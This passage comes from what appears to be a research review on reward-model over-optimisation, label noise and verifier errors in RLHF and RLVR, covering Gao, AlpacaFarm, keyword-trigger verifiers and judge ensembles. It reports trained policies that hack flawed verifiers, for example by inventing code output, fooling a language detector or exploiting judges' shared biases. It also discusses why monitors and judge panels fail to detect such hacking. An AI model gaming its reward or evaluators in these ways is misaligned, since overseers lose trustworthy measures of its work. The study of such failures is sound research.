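An experiment by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, supports this explanation. They trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. With noiseless labels, the proxies gave similar scores at first, but the variance between their scores almost tripled when PPO optimised the average. The proxies had learned similar rules for familiar responses but extended them differently to new ones, and label noise can't have caused this because there was none.

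A natural remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy each time, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They didn't test this result, which assumes the coefficients stay the same and distances add up from round to round.

Perfectly consistent labels also leave out how confident the gold evaluator was. A pair with almost equal gold scores gets the same label as a pair with a clear winner, so the proxy's scores don't reflect that confidence. Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies' scores to correct for this. The rescaling doesn't affect which response best-of-n selects.

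### Later experiments

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. They trained on comparisons from 46,000 prompts. They report that cautious ways of combining several proxies practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, both with and without label noise. This implies single proxies over-optimised on clean labels too.

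Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, and their gold evaluator was the 7-billion-parameter reward model that AlpacaFarm's developers had trained on human preferences. Therefore, the simplicity of AlpacaFarm's prompts probably does not explain why quality never fell under GPT-4's labels.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

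Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate proxy. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimisation with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The study compared algorithms and model sizes, so it shows how widespread over-optimisation is but provides little evidence about the role of noise. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applied the gold-model design to these methods, using a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B both to label the comparisons and to calculate win-rates.

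The experiment most like AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 arm is in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a judging language model as the gold evaluator instead of a network that outputs a score. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, froze it, and had it label about 21,800 pairs of stories. It judged each pair in both orders, and they dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. They trained smaller judges, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the remaining labels. The small judges then compared new pairs of stories from the policy, which learned from their verdicts through DPO.

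The gold evaluator's Elo ratings of the policies often fell late in training. On this scale, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of the time. Between their peak and the end of training, policies lost an average of 60 points if their judges gave a verdict immediately and 130 if their judges reasoned first. These averages overstate the decline, because a run's peak is the highest of about 47 imprecise ratings and would usually exceed the last one by chance. But one policy fell from 803 to 501, which is harder to attribute to chance, and the largest policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked about 130 steps into a run of roughly 460.

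Raychev and colleagues also found that training with a judge of 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge, which had 82.3% accuracy. Accuracy on the original stories evidently didn't guarantee accuracy on the stories the policy later wrote. This complicates a hypothesis from Gao and colleagues, who proposed that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation and found weak evidence for it.

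Noiseless labels are still a common default. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* follows Gao and colleagues in using them for its main experiments and adds noise as a robustness check. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) simulates its labeller with noiseless preferences under the true reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) replaces human feedback with a large gold model, on the reasoning that a small proxy imitating that model resembles a large proxy imitating people. By contrast, *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) converts gold scores into Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the lower-scoring response sometimes wins.

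### Why quality did not fall under GPT-4's labels

These results conflict with AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 arm, where win-rates kept rising. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues, noiseless arm | Raychev and colleagues | Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | 6B reward model | 7B reward model | 32B judging model | One GPT-4 prompt |
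| Proxy size | 3M to 3B | 7M to 1.3B | 0.6B to 14B | 7B |
| Training comparisons | 90,000 | 46,000 | About 21,800 | 10,000 |
| Largest n | 60,000 | 12,500 | Best-of-n not used | 1,024 |
| Measure of quality | Average gold score | Average gold score | Elo rating | Win-rate against Davinci003 |
| Who judges | Same reward model | Same reward model | Same judging model | Same GPT-4 prompt |
| Does quality fall? | Yes | Yes, with single proxies | In some runs | No |

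The amount of label noise can't explain the difference. The GPT-4 arm showed no decline even though its labels were noisier, with an evaluator variance of 10% compared with none for Gao and colleagues' labels. Even if noise above some threshold caused the decline in AlpacaFarm, over-optimisation in general doesn't require that much noise.

The number of comparisons doesn't help either. AlpacaFarm had the fewest, which should have produced a worse proxy and an earlier decline.

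Proxy size is a more promising explanation. AlpacaFarm's proxy was more than twice as large as the largest one Gao and colleagues used, and it started from a model that had already been trained to follow instructions. Dubois and colleagues suggest that low variability makes an evaluator "very easy" for a proxy to emulate. That could be true of a 7-billion-parameter proxy, particularly if GPT-4's choices between a small model's answers depended mostly on obvious features such as length. But a 12-million-parameter proxy might fail to learn the same preferences, however consistent GPT-4's choices were.

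The range of n could matter just as much. In the illustration above, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from n = 147 to about n = 1,400, beyond the largest n that Dubois and colleagues tried. With a slightly better proxy, the decline could therefore still occur, but only at values of n they didn't test. Their PPO runs are harder to explain this way, because PPO can move much further from the starting policy than best-of-1024 does.

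The choice of measure could also hide a decline. Suppose optimisation improves 95% of responses by 0.2 points and makes the other 5% worse by 5 points. The average gold score falls by 0.06, but the win-rate may rise, because a terrible response counts as one loss, just as a slightly inferior one does. Win-rates can still reveal over-optimisation, as they did in AlpacaFarm's noisy arm, but they are less sensitive than average scores to rare but severe failures.

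All four experiments used self-grading, so self-grading alone can't explain why only one showed no decline. It can still hide problems. In one of Raychev and colleagues' configurations, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line when the gold evaluator's rating of the policy peaked. A human reading several of the stories would probably have noticed the repetition sooner.

None of these studies isolates the cause. Dubois and colleagues varied label noise and Gao and colleagues varied proxy size and data, each within their own set-up, but neither group tested the differences between the two experiments one at a time. A direct test would take AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 labels, train proxies ranging from a few million to 7 billion parameters, and extend best-of-n to 60,000 samples. If quality fell only for the small proxies, proxy size would be the explanation. If it fell for the 7-billion-parameter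 proxy somewhere beyond n = 1,024, the explanation would be that the original experiment stopped too early.

Until someone runs that test, proxy size and the range of n seem the most likely explanations. Both are compatible with AlpacaFarm's finding that random flips make the decline start earlier.

### A decline in the wrong place

Supporters of human-like noise can accept all of this and still object that quality peaks at the wrong n in a noiseless simulator. Choosing n from a simulator where quality peaks at n = 1,400 would be a mistake if quality with human raters peaks near n = 16, even though both curves eventually fall. Coste and colleagues added a noisy condition for a related reason. They considered noiseless labels unrealistic because human annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons.

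How much this objection matters depends on the experiment's purpose. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how over-optimisation changes with proxy size and data, and consistent labels let them measure those trends with less scatter. They never claimed that their peaks would match those of human raters. They list validation of the synthetic setting as future work, and warn that results might not transfer because reward models' scores are substantially correlated. If the gold evaluator and the proxy make the same errors, the measured decline will probably start later than the real one.

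An experimenter could move the peak earlier without adding noise by shrinking the proxy or using fewer comparisons. With α = 1, a peak at n = 16 requires β of about 0.37. But peaks at the same n can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Majority votes could improve a proxy trained on inconsistent human labels, but a simulator with a perfectly consistent evaluator would show no benefit, because the evaluator would give the same answer every time.

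## The view that the kind of error matters more than its amount

Other researchers argue that an evaluator's error rate is a poor guide to how easily a policy can game it. A policy can exploit an error only if the error recurs whenever the policy repeats the behaviour that caused it. If so, an evaluator with one small, fixed flaw can be easier to game than one that makes frequent random errors.

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no proxy reward model. A verifier, such as a test suite or a judging language model, marks each response correct or incorrect, and the policy trains directly on these verdicts. The policy usually writes several responses to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

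### Why random errors cancel out

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive accepts a wrong response, and a false negative rejects a correct one. If each occurs at random at a fixed rate, a correct response earns 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong response earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

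With both rates at 30%, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones receive 0.3. The reward still favors correct responses, but the difference is only 40% of what a perfect verifier would give. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a theoretical analysis in which the policy learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing when J is zero and collapses when J is negative.

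Suppose a verifier is always right, except that it accepts any response containing a certain word. The policy answers correctly 20% of the time and happens to use the word in 1% of its responses, so the verifier is wrong about only 0.8% of responses. But a response with the word always earns a reward of 1, while a response without it earns 0.2 on average, so training makes the word more common and the verifier's error rate rises. Once every response contains the word, they all earn the same reward, and the policy stops learning from it.

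### What fixed flaws do to training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always check the answer. They trained two language models, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3, and introduced a different error into the verifier for each run. With a perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

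Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. A verifier that consistently rejected correct answers written in a common format had the same effect, because the models stopped using that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, although at first it rejected nearly all the correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo found a way to fool the language detector.

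Consistent false positives did more damage. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 of a 500-step run, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving well short of the performance they reached with a perfect verifier.

Other verifiers accepted any response that contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was a polite opening word, the model added it and otherwise kept reasoning sensibly. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier. Under the same rule, a keyword that named a programming language led the model to write imitation code and invent its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

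Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's "conditional advantage". This is how far above or below their group's average the responses containing the trigger would score under a perfect verifier. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and tended to produce a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared as the model learned to answer correctly.

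In their most telling comparison, the researchers took the verifier that accepted near misses and halved its tolerance, so that it accepted them only above the right answer or only below it. On the same responses, the new verifier could not make more mistakes than the old one. Yet training with it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push the model into systematically overestimating or underestimating. A lower error rate therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, at least on this one simple task with planted errors.

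### False positives and false negatives

When a false negative withholds reward from good behaviour, the policy can often find another way to behave well. A false positive rewards bad behaviour, and if the error recurs, the policy can collect that reward every time. Even when errors are random, false positives seem slightly worse than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming-task experiment that held J at 0.3 and varied the mix of errors. The final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

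False negatives still reduce performance. In another experiment from the survey, correcting a rule-based checker's natural false negatives raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Language-model judges tend to make the more dangerous kind of error, accepting wrong answers. On one mathematics benchmark, according to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The survey also describes exceptions, including a reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct responses but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

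*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares random errors with real judges. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 374 programming problems, and unit tests on 90 others measured its progress. The model scored 0.487 before training.

| Reward used in training | Peak score on unit tests | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, no errors | 0.900 | 4 |
| Unit tests, 10% of prompts' verdicts inverted | 0.891 | 6 |
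| Unit tests, 10% of single responses' verdicts inverted | 0.864 | 2 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 1 |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 1 |

When the noise inverted all the verdicts on a prompt's responses together, the model's average score late in training stayed within one point of the error-free runs at noise rates up to 20%. The confidence interval at 20%, however, allows for a loss of 2.9 points. Scores fell substantially only at 40% and above.

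The small judge caused far more harm than a judge with 10% random noise. Both accepted over 90% of the correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the small judge accepted were wrong. This fits the idea that false positives cause most of the harm.

But this is weak evidence, because there was only one run per judge and the judges differ in how often they err as well as in the kinds of errors they make. Each judge also graded a different policy's programs. A policy that gets worse writes more wrong programs, which can raise the share of wrong programs among those accepted even if the judge hasn't changed. A better test would be to measure the small judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, add random errors to the unit tests at the same rates, and see whether the policy still ended up near 0.70.

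A judge's overall accuracy also may not show where it makes errors. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts at temperature 0. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. But choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the gain that a perfect choice would have achieved over a random one. Much of the correlation came from differences in overall response quality between prompts, which don't help to choose between responses to the same prompt. The judge also gave two responses the same score about two-thirds of the time.

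Asking the judge directly which of two responses was better worked better, raising the share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2% on a separate set of pairs. This is encouraging for preference simulations, which usually rely on comparisons.

### Which flaws spread during training

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) had a model replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but their verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so a model could earn full reward by copying it.

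The researchers first trained a small language model on demonstrations that were 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The verifier accepts a share p of responses, and a share q of those are wrong. If it never rejects a correct response, the share of all responses that are correct is p(1 − q). The policy's reward depends only on p, but the share of correct responses falls whenever q grows fast enough to outweigh the rise in p. Here, p ended at 0.994 and q at about 0.978.

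The starting value of q strongly affected the results. In a simplified version of the experiment with no language model, correctness fell throughout training when half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and rose throughout when 10% were wrong. In the full experiment, the language model had already seen the exploit in its demonstrations, so the results show how quickly a known exploit can take over but provide little evidence about how often a policy would discover one.

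Accidental flaws can be much less harmful than planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a widely used set of programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems. One arm of the experiment based rewards on the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used a different set of about 105 per problem. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main analysis before collecting the data.

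The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, yet the two arms did almost equally well on new problems. The arm with more tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with an upper bound of 0.75, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The false-positive rate stayed flat throughout training. Two other models, each with about a billion parameters, gave broadly similar results.

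These flaws recurred, since the same wrong program would pass the same tests every time, but the policy didn't learn to exploit them. Zhang found that the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none looked like a deliberate trick. Only about half of the apparent false positives were wrong, because the larger test set also contains mistakes.

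A longer run or a larger model might produce different results. Zhang found no growth in false positives at twice the original training length, but he makes no claims beyond that. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) argue in *Wrong the Same Way* that these differences arise because a flaw spreads when the same wrong behaviour earns reward on many prompts. Their experiment used 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a network with about 100,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the exact probability of every answer. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors constant.

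| | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, a different wrong answer for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, the same wrong answer for every problem | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The effect comes from sharing one network across all the problems. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer to one problem, training makes that answer more likely on the others too, and when a verifier rejects it, training makes it less likely on all of them. A wrong answer that earns reward on only one problem and is penalised on many therefore becomes less likely overall. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared the same wrong answer.

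Under ideal optimisation with a KL penalty, the policy raises the probability of correct responses and false positives by the same factor, because both earn a reward of 1. The share of accepted responses that are wrong therefore does not change, and any growth in that share comes from the way real training updates a shared network.

The increase from 12.8% to 16.0% is uncertain. Ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, which is below the starting level. At triple the learning rate, however, all ten runs ended above the starting level. Sharing led to more hacking at every learning rate where training remained stable, but the learning rate determined whether training amplified the flaw or only suppressed it less. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy could differ by up to 38 points between two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors.

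They suggest this as a hypothesis for why earlier studies disagree, and it fits several of the results. A keyword that works on every sum is a widely shared flaw, whereas Zhang's weak tests accept different wrong programs for different problems. Most known biases of language-model judges are more like the keyword flaw. A judge that favours long or confident responses does so on almost every prompt, so a policy can learn one habit that earns reward nearly everywhere.

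### Why averaging evaluators helps only partly

A common precaution is to have several evaluators vote, which reduces false positives without eliminating them. Suppose three evaluators each accept a certain wrong response 20% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote accepts it 10.4% of the time. Requiring all three to agree reduces this to 0.8% but creates more false negatives. If each evaluator also independently rejects 10% of correct responses, the panel rejects 27.1% of them.

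The calculation also assumes that the verifiers make mistakes independently. If all three accept any response that begins with a particular phrase, a policy that begins its responses with that phrase passes every vote.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the corresponding mathematics for numerical scores. Suppose each of m judges gives a score equal to the response's true quality plus an error with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The error in the panel's average score then has a variance of

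σ² · [1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m]

If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is zero and nine judges reduce the variance to a ninth. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges only halve the variance, about as much as two independent judges would. Even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones. A correlation of 0.44 may be realistic, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found nine frontier models carried about two effective votes.

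Optimisation makes the remaining error more important, because best-of-n doesn't choose a response at random. It favours responses whose quality the panel overestimates. Afrin and Shihab show that the winning response's score will overstate its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the panel's error. This leaves out any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, which can't affect the choice. In units of σ, the limits are:

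| Panel | n = 16 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Nine judges, independent errors | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Nine judges, correlation of 0.44 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The limits hold only if large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed errors can be much worse. Even with independent errors, some exploitable error remains and grows as the search gets longer. A panel with correlated errors at n = 16 allows more overstatement than an independent panel at n = 1,024.

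Disagreement among judges is a poor warning sign of reward hacking because it doesn't reveal the errors they share. For m judges whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m, which shrinks as their errors become more alike. Judges with exactly the same flaw agree perfectly on the responses that exploit it. High disagreement may mean that the errors are largely independent, in which case averaging the scores will remove much of the error.

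AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators probably share many mistakes, because they rely on only three models. Their disagreements make the pool look more like a crowd but don't necessarily make it much harder to game.

### When the labeller is also the judge

When the same evaluator labels the training comparisons and grades the final policy, it gives higher grades to responses that exploit its systematic errors. A simulation whose evaluator always picks the longer response would therefore show no reward hacking.

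Moya and colleagues prove that closer monitoring of the training run can't solve this problem. They compare a case where every response the verifier accepts is correct with a case where some are wrong. The verdicts are identical in both cases, so the responses, rewards and updates follow the same distribution. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases.

Afrin and Shihab reach a similar conclusion about panels of judges. If we add any amount to a response's true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, the scores don't change, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the response is good or all the judges overrate it.

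Randomly flipping labels doesn't remove a judge's bias. If the judge always prefers the more confident response, flipping 25% of its labels still leaves 75% favouring confidence, and a proxy will learn the same bias. AlpacaFarm's noisy labels likewise produced a policy that improved only as measured by the simulator.

Detecting this kind of hacking requires information from outside the evaluator. Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers for correctness during training and used the results to adjust the updates. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter and 2.2% when they audited none.

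Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing so every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the harm in cases that would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse required using the perfect verifier every second step, and even then the models usually kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

Both remedies rely on a perfect check, which doesn't exist for an essay or a piece of advice. The usual substitute is a second judge, which may have the same weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to fool a separate gold judge. In the same experiment, policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

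Human graders are more likely to have different flaws, but their random errors can make the evaluator look worse than it is. When researchers measure several judges against one noisy human score, the noise in that score looks like an error that all the judges share. The same problem inflates the bias figures in AlpacaEval. Afrin and Shihab propose calculating each judge's error against two reference scores with independent errors, then taking the covariance between the two sets of judge errors, which removes the references' noise on average.

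Some results from the verifier experiments don't carry over to preference simulations, because a proxy learns from a fixed set of comparisons. A bias towards longer responses would affect thousands of AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons, so its proxy would almost certainly learn it. But a trigger that occurs in one response in 10,000 would appear only about twice in the dataset, and the proxy would probably not learn it. A policy trained directly on the judge's verdicts could still come across the trigger later and exploit it. A learned proxy may therefore leave out some of an evaluator's rarer flaws while adding errors of its own.

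Comparisons also cancel any error that affects both responses equally. If two responses are equally confident, a bias towards confidence doesn't affect the choice between them. But a policy can keep producing slightly more confident responses as it is optimised, so the cancellation protects against this bias only while its responses remain equally confident.

### The harm that random errors do

Supporters of human-like noise can fairly reply that random errors aren't harmless. Most training runs have a fixed budget, so a policy that learns more slowly may finish with lower quality. How much lower is a matter of dispute. Gupta and Joshi report these results, among others:

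- A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise.
- In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model collapsed with only 30% of rewards inverted, although the theory predicts slower learning at that rate.
- In another study, independent random errors cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. That study had left out a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

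Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers add the noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, inverting the verdicts on single responses did more harm than inverting all the verdicts on a prompt. Inverting every verdict on a prompt exactly reverses the update, so if this happens 10% of the time, the average update keeps its direction and loses 20% of its strength. Errors on single responses scramble the rankings within a group, and different mistakes don't simply reverse one another.

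Part of this view comes from using the word "noise" for fixed errors. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Performance fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors stay the same each time the model sees the problem, so the result doesn't show what random errors would do. Almost all of this evidence also comes from one model family, as 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

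For preference simulations, the more serious objection is that random errors in the labels may become systematic errors in the proxy. A noisy verifier's errors are independent each time it judges a response, so a policy that repeats a lucky mistake won't keep earning reward for it. A preference dataset, however, records each label once, and the proxy trains on those fixed labels. If the randomly flipped labels favour some bad habit, the proxy may learn to reward that habit every time the policy produces it. The claim that policies can't exploit random errors therefore applies to the evaluator's verdicts, but not necessarily to a proxy trained on them.

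## How random labelling errors turn into errors a policy can exploit

Random label flips can make a proxy persistently reward a bad habit. We can use theory to determine how much information the flips destroy and what else has to go wrong before more optimisation makes responses worse.

### What flips do to a preference

Suppose that response A would beat response B with probability p, and an experimenter then reverses each recorded label with probability ε. A wins in the record if it won and kept its label, or if it lost and the label was flipped:

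q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

At a flip rate of ε = 0.25, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.7, 0.6 becomes 0.55 and 0.5 stays the same. Probabilities move towards 0.5, but no preference reverses as long as ε is below one half. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which estimates flip rates with this model, notes that the rate is identifiable only below one half. A 75% flip rate applied to the opposite preferences would produce the same labels as a 25% rate applied to the true ones.

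With unlimited data, a flexible enough proxy would rank the responses correctly despite random label flips. If the pairs are random draws from one policy, fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score that reproduces its average win rate against the others. Flipping each label with probability ε < 1/2 changes an average win rate of w to ε + (1 − 2ε)w, so a response with a higher w still gets a higher score.

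### What a noisy label is worth

Real datasets are limited, and there the loss is large. Suppose responses with a certain feature win 55% of otherwise even pairs. With 25% flips they win 52.5%, so the feature's advantage has halved, while the chance variation in a sample of labels is about the same size as before. Detecting half the advantage against the same variation takes four times as many labels. In general, a label on a nearly even pair carries (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one. For other pairs, the share is

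(1 − 2ε)² · p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

which is smaller still when one response is clearly better:

| Flip rate | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth, nearly even pairs | The same, when one response wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,400 | 3,900 |
| 17.5% | 4,200 | 2,100 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 1,100 |
| 35% | 900 | 340 |

The same factor appears in Im and Li's (2025) theory of DPO and similar methods, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They find that when the two kinds of examples are hard to tell apart, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. When the examples are well separated, the error on new pairs stays near zero until ε gets close to one half. These guarantees cover new pairs from the same distribution, not the unusual responses that optimisation produces. The theory in *Revisiting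 scaling laws for reward optimization* also needs more comparisons before its scaling trend applies to noisy labels.

At a 25% flip rate, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons would carry at most as much information as about 2,500 unflipped ones, barely more than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than guessing. The threshold may be different for AlpacaFarm's larger proxy, but the flips could have done their damage simply by removing most of the information in the data.

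### How chance errors become permanent

A habit that makes responses slightly worse might win only 45% of otherwise even pairs. If one response in 200 has the habit, about 100 of 10,000 pairs will contain one response with it and one without. With clean labels, the habit has a 16% chance of winning more of those pairs than it loses, in which case the proxy will probably learn to reward it. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels raises the habit's expected win rate to 47.5% and the chance of this mistake to 31%. With that much noise, it would take 400 pairs in which only one response has the habit to bring the chance back to 16%.

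A proxy can make this kind of mistake about many rare habits. Some of these mistakes penalise harmless behaviour, which does little damage. Others reward bad habits, and the policy picks up those habits because optimisation favours whatever raises the score.

The proxy's mistakes stay fixed during reinforcement learning, so the policy can keep exploiting them, whereas a noisy verifier's random errors change from one judgement to the next.

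The distinction between fresh noise and a trained proxy's fixed errors matters less in a single round of best-of-n, because the proxy scores each response only once and a lucky score wins whether or not it would recur. It matters again if the researchers rescore the winner, because fresh noise would be drawn independently and would probably give a lower score, while a trained proxy would return the same one.

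*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* reports that estimating the flip rate on the comparisons used for fitting underestimates it, presumably because the reward was fitted to some of the flips as if they were real preferences. The study therefore estimates the rate on held-out comparisons.

### Smaller rewards and the KL penalty

Flipped labels also shrink the gaps between the proxy's scores. A response that is preferred 90% of the time should lead by 2.2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, but if 25% of labels are flipped, it wins only 70% of recorded comparisons and leads by 0.85. Even a response that is always preferred would win only 75% of recorded comparisons and lead by 1.1 points.

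*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports a related effect in trained reward models, where random label flips affected confidence before performance. On one dataset, the calibration error (the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes) fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 with 30% flips, as would be expected if the flips had made an overconfident model less confident.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so the scale of the rewards doesn't affect it. But under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the better response's relative odds by 81 when its reward lead is 2.2 points and by only 5.4 when the lead is 0.85. At the same β, a policy trained on noisy labels therefore stays closer to its starting point, which could hide over-optimisation.

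Lowering β to compensate restores the weight of the real differences, but it also magnifies the chance errors, which the flips had not shrunk in the same way. To see how noise affects the proxy, an experimenter should compare policies at the same KL divergence or use best-of-n.

The penalty cannot correct the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever penalty they used, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also argues from theory that the penalty limits the damage without repairing the proxy, and calls it a "last-resort hedge".

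### Selecting for luck

Noise in the proxy's scores need not make quality fall. Suppose that each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected quality of a response with score s is

s · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the variances are equal, half of any high score is luck. Researchers call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The expected quality of the best-of-n response, in standard deviations above the starting average, is:

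| | No error | Error variance equal to quality variance | Error variance four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| n = 1,024 | 3.25 | 2.30 | 1.45 |

Noise makes the search less effective, but the selected response's true quality still rises with n, as does the amount by which its score overestimates that quality. When noise and true quality have equal variances, the highest-scoring of 1,024 responses has an average score of about 4.6, twice its true quality. An experimenter would see a widening gap between the proxy and gold curves without any over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues derive a version of the formula, which is why they attribute the decline in their own gold scores mainly to unfamiliar responses.

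Independent noise could even postpone a decline that has another cause. Suppose quality peaks at n = 16 under a flawed proxy trained on clean labels. If we add independent noise with the same variance as the proxy's scores, it takes an n of about 100 to find responses that the original proxy scored as highly as those selected at n = 16, so the peak would come later.

In AlpacaFarm, adding flips made the decline start earlier, so the flips can't have acted only as independent noise on each response's score. More likely, they gave the proxy the wrong weights for features that many responses share, like the bad habit in the example above.

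### Errors with heavy tails

Independent errors can undo the benefits of search if very large errors are common enough. Suppose that a response is worth either 0 or 1 and the proxy gives it a score of 11. It is either a good response with an error of 10 or a bad one with an error of 11. How much the score favours the first explanation depends on how quickly large errors become rare:

| Distribution of the errors | How much likelier an error of 10 is than one of 11 | At ever higher scores this ratio | Quality under best-of-n as n grows |
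|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | About 36,000 times | Grows without limit | Keeps improving |
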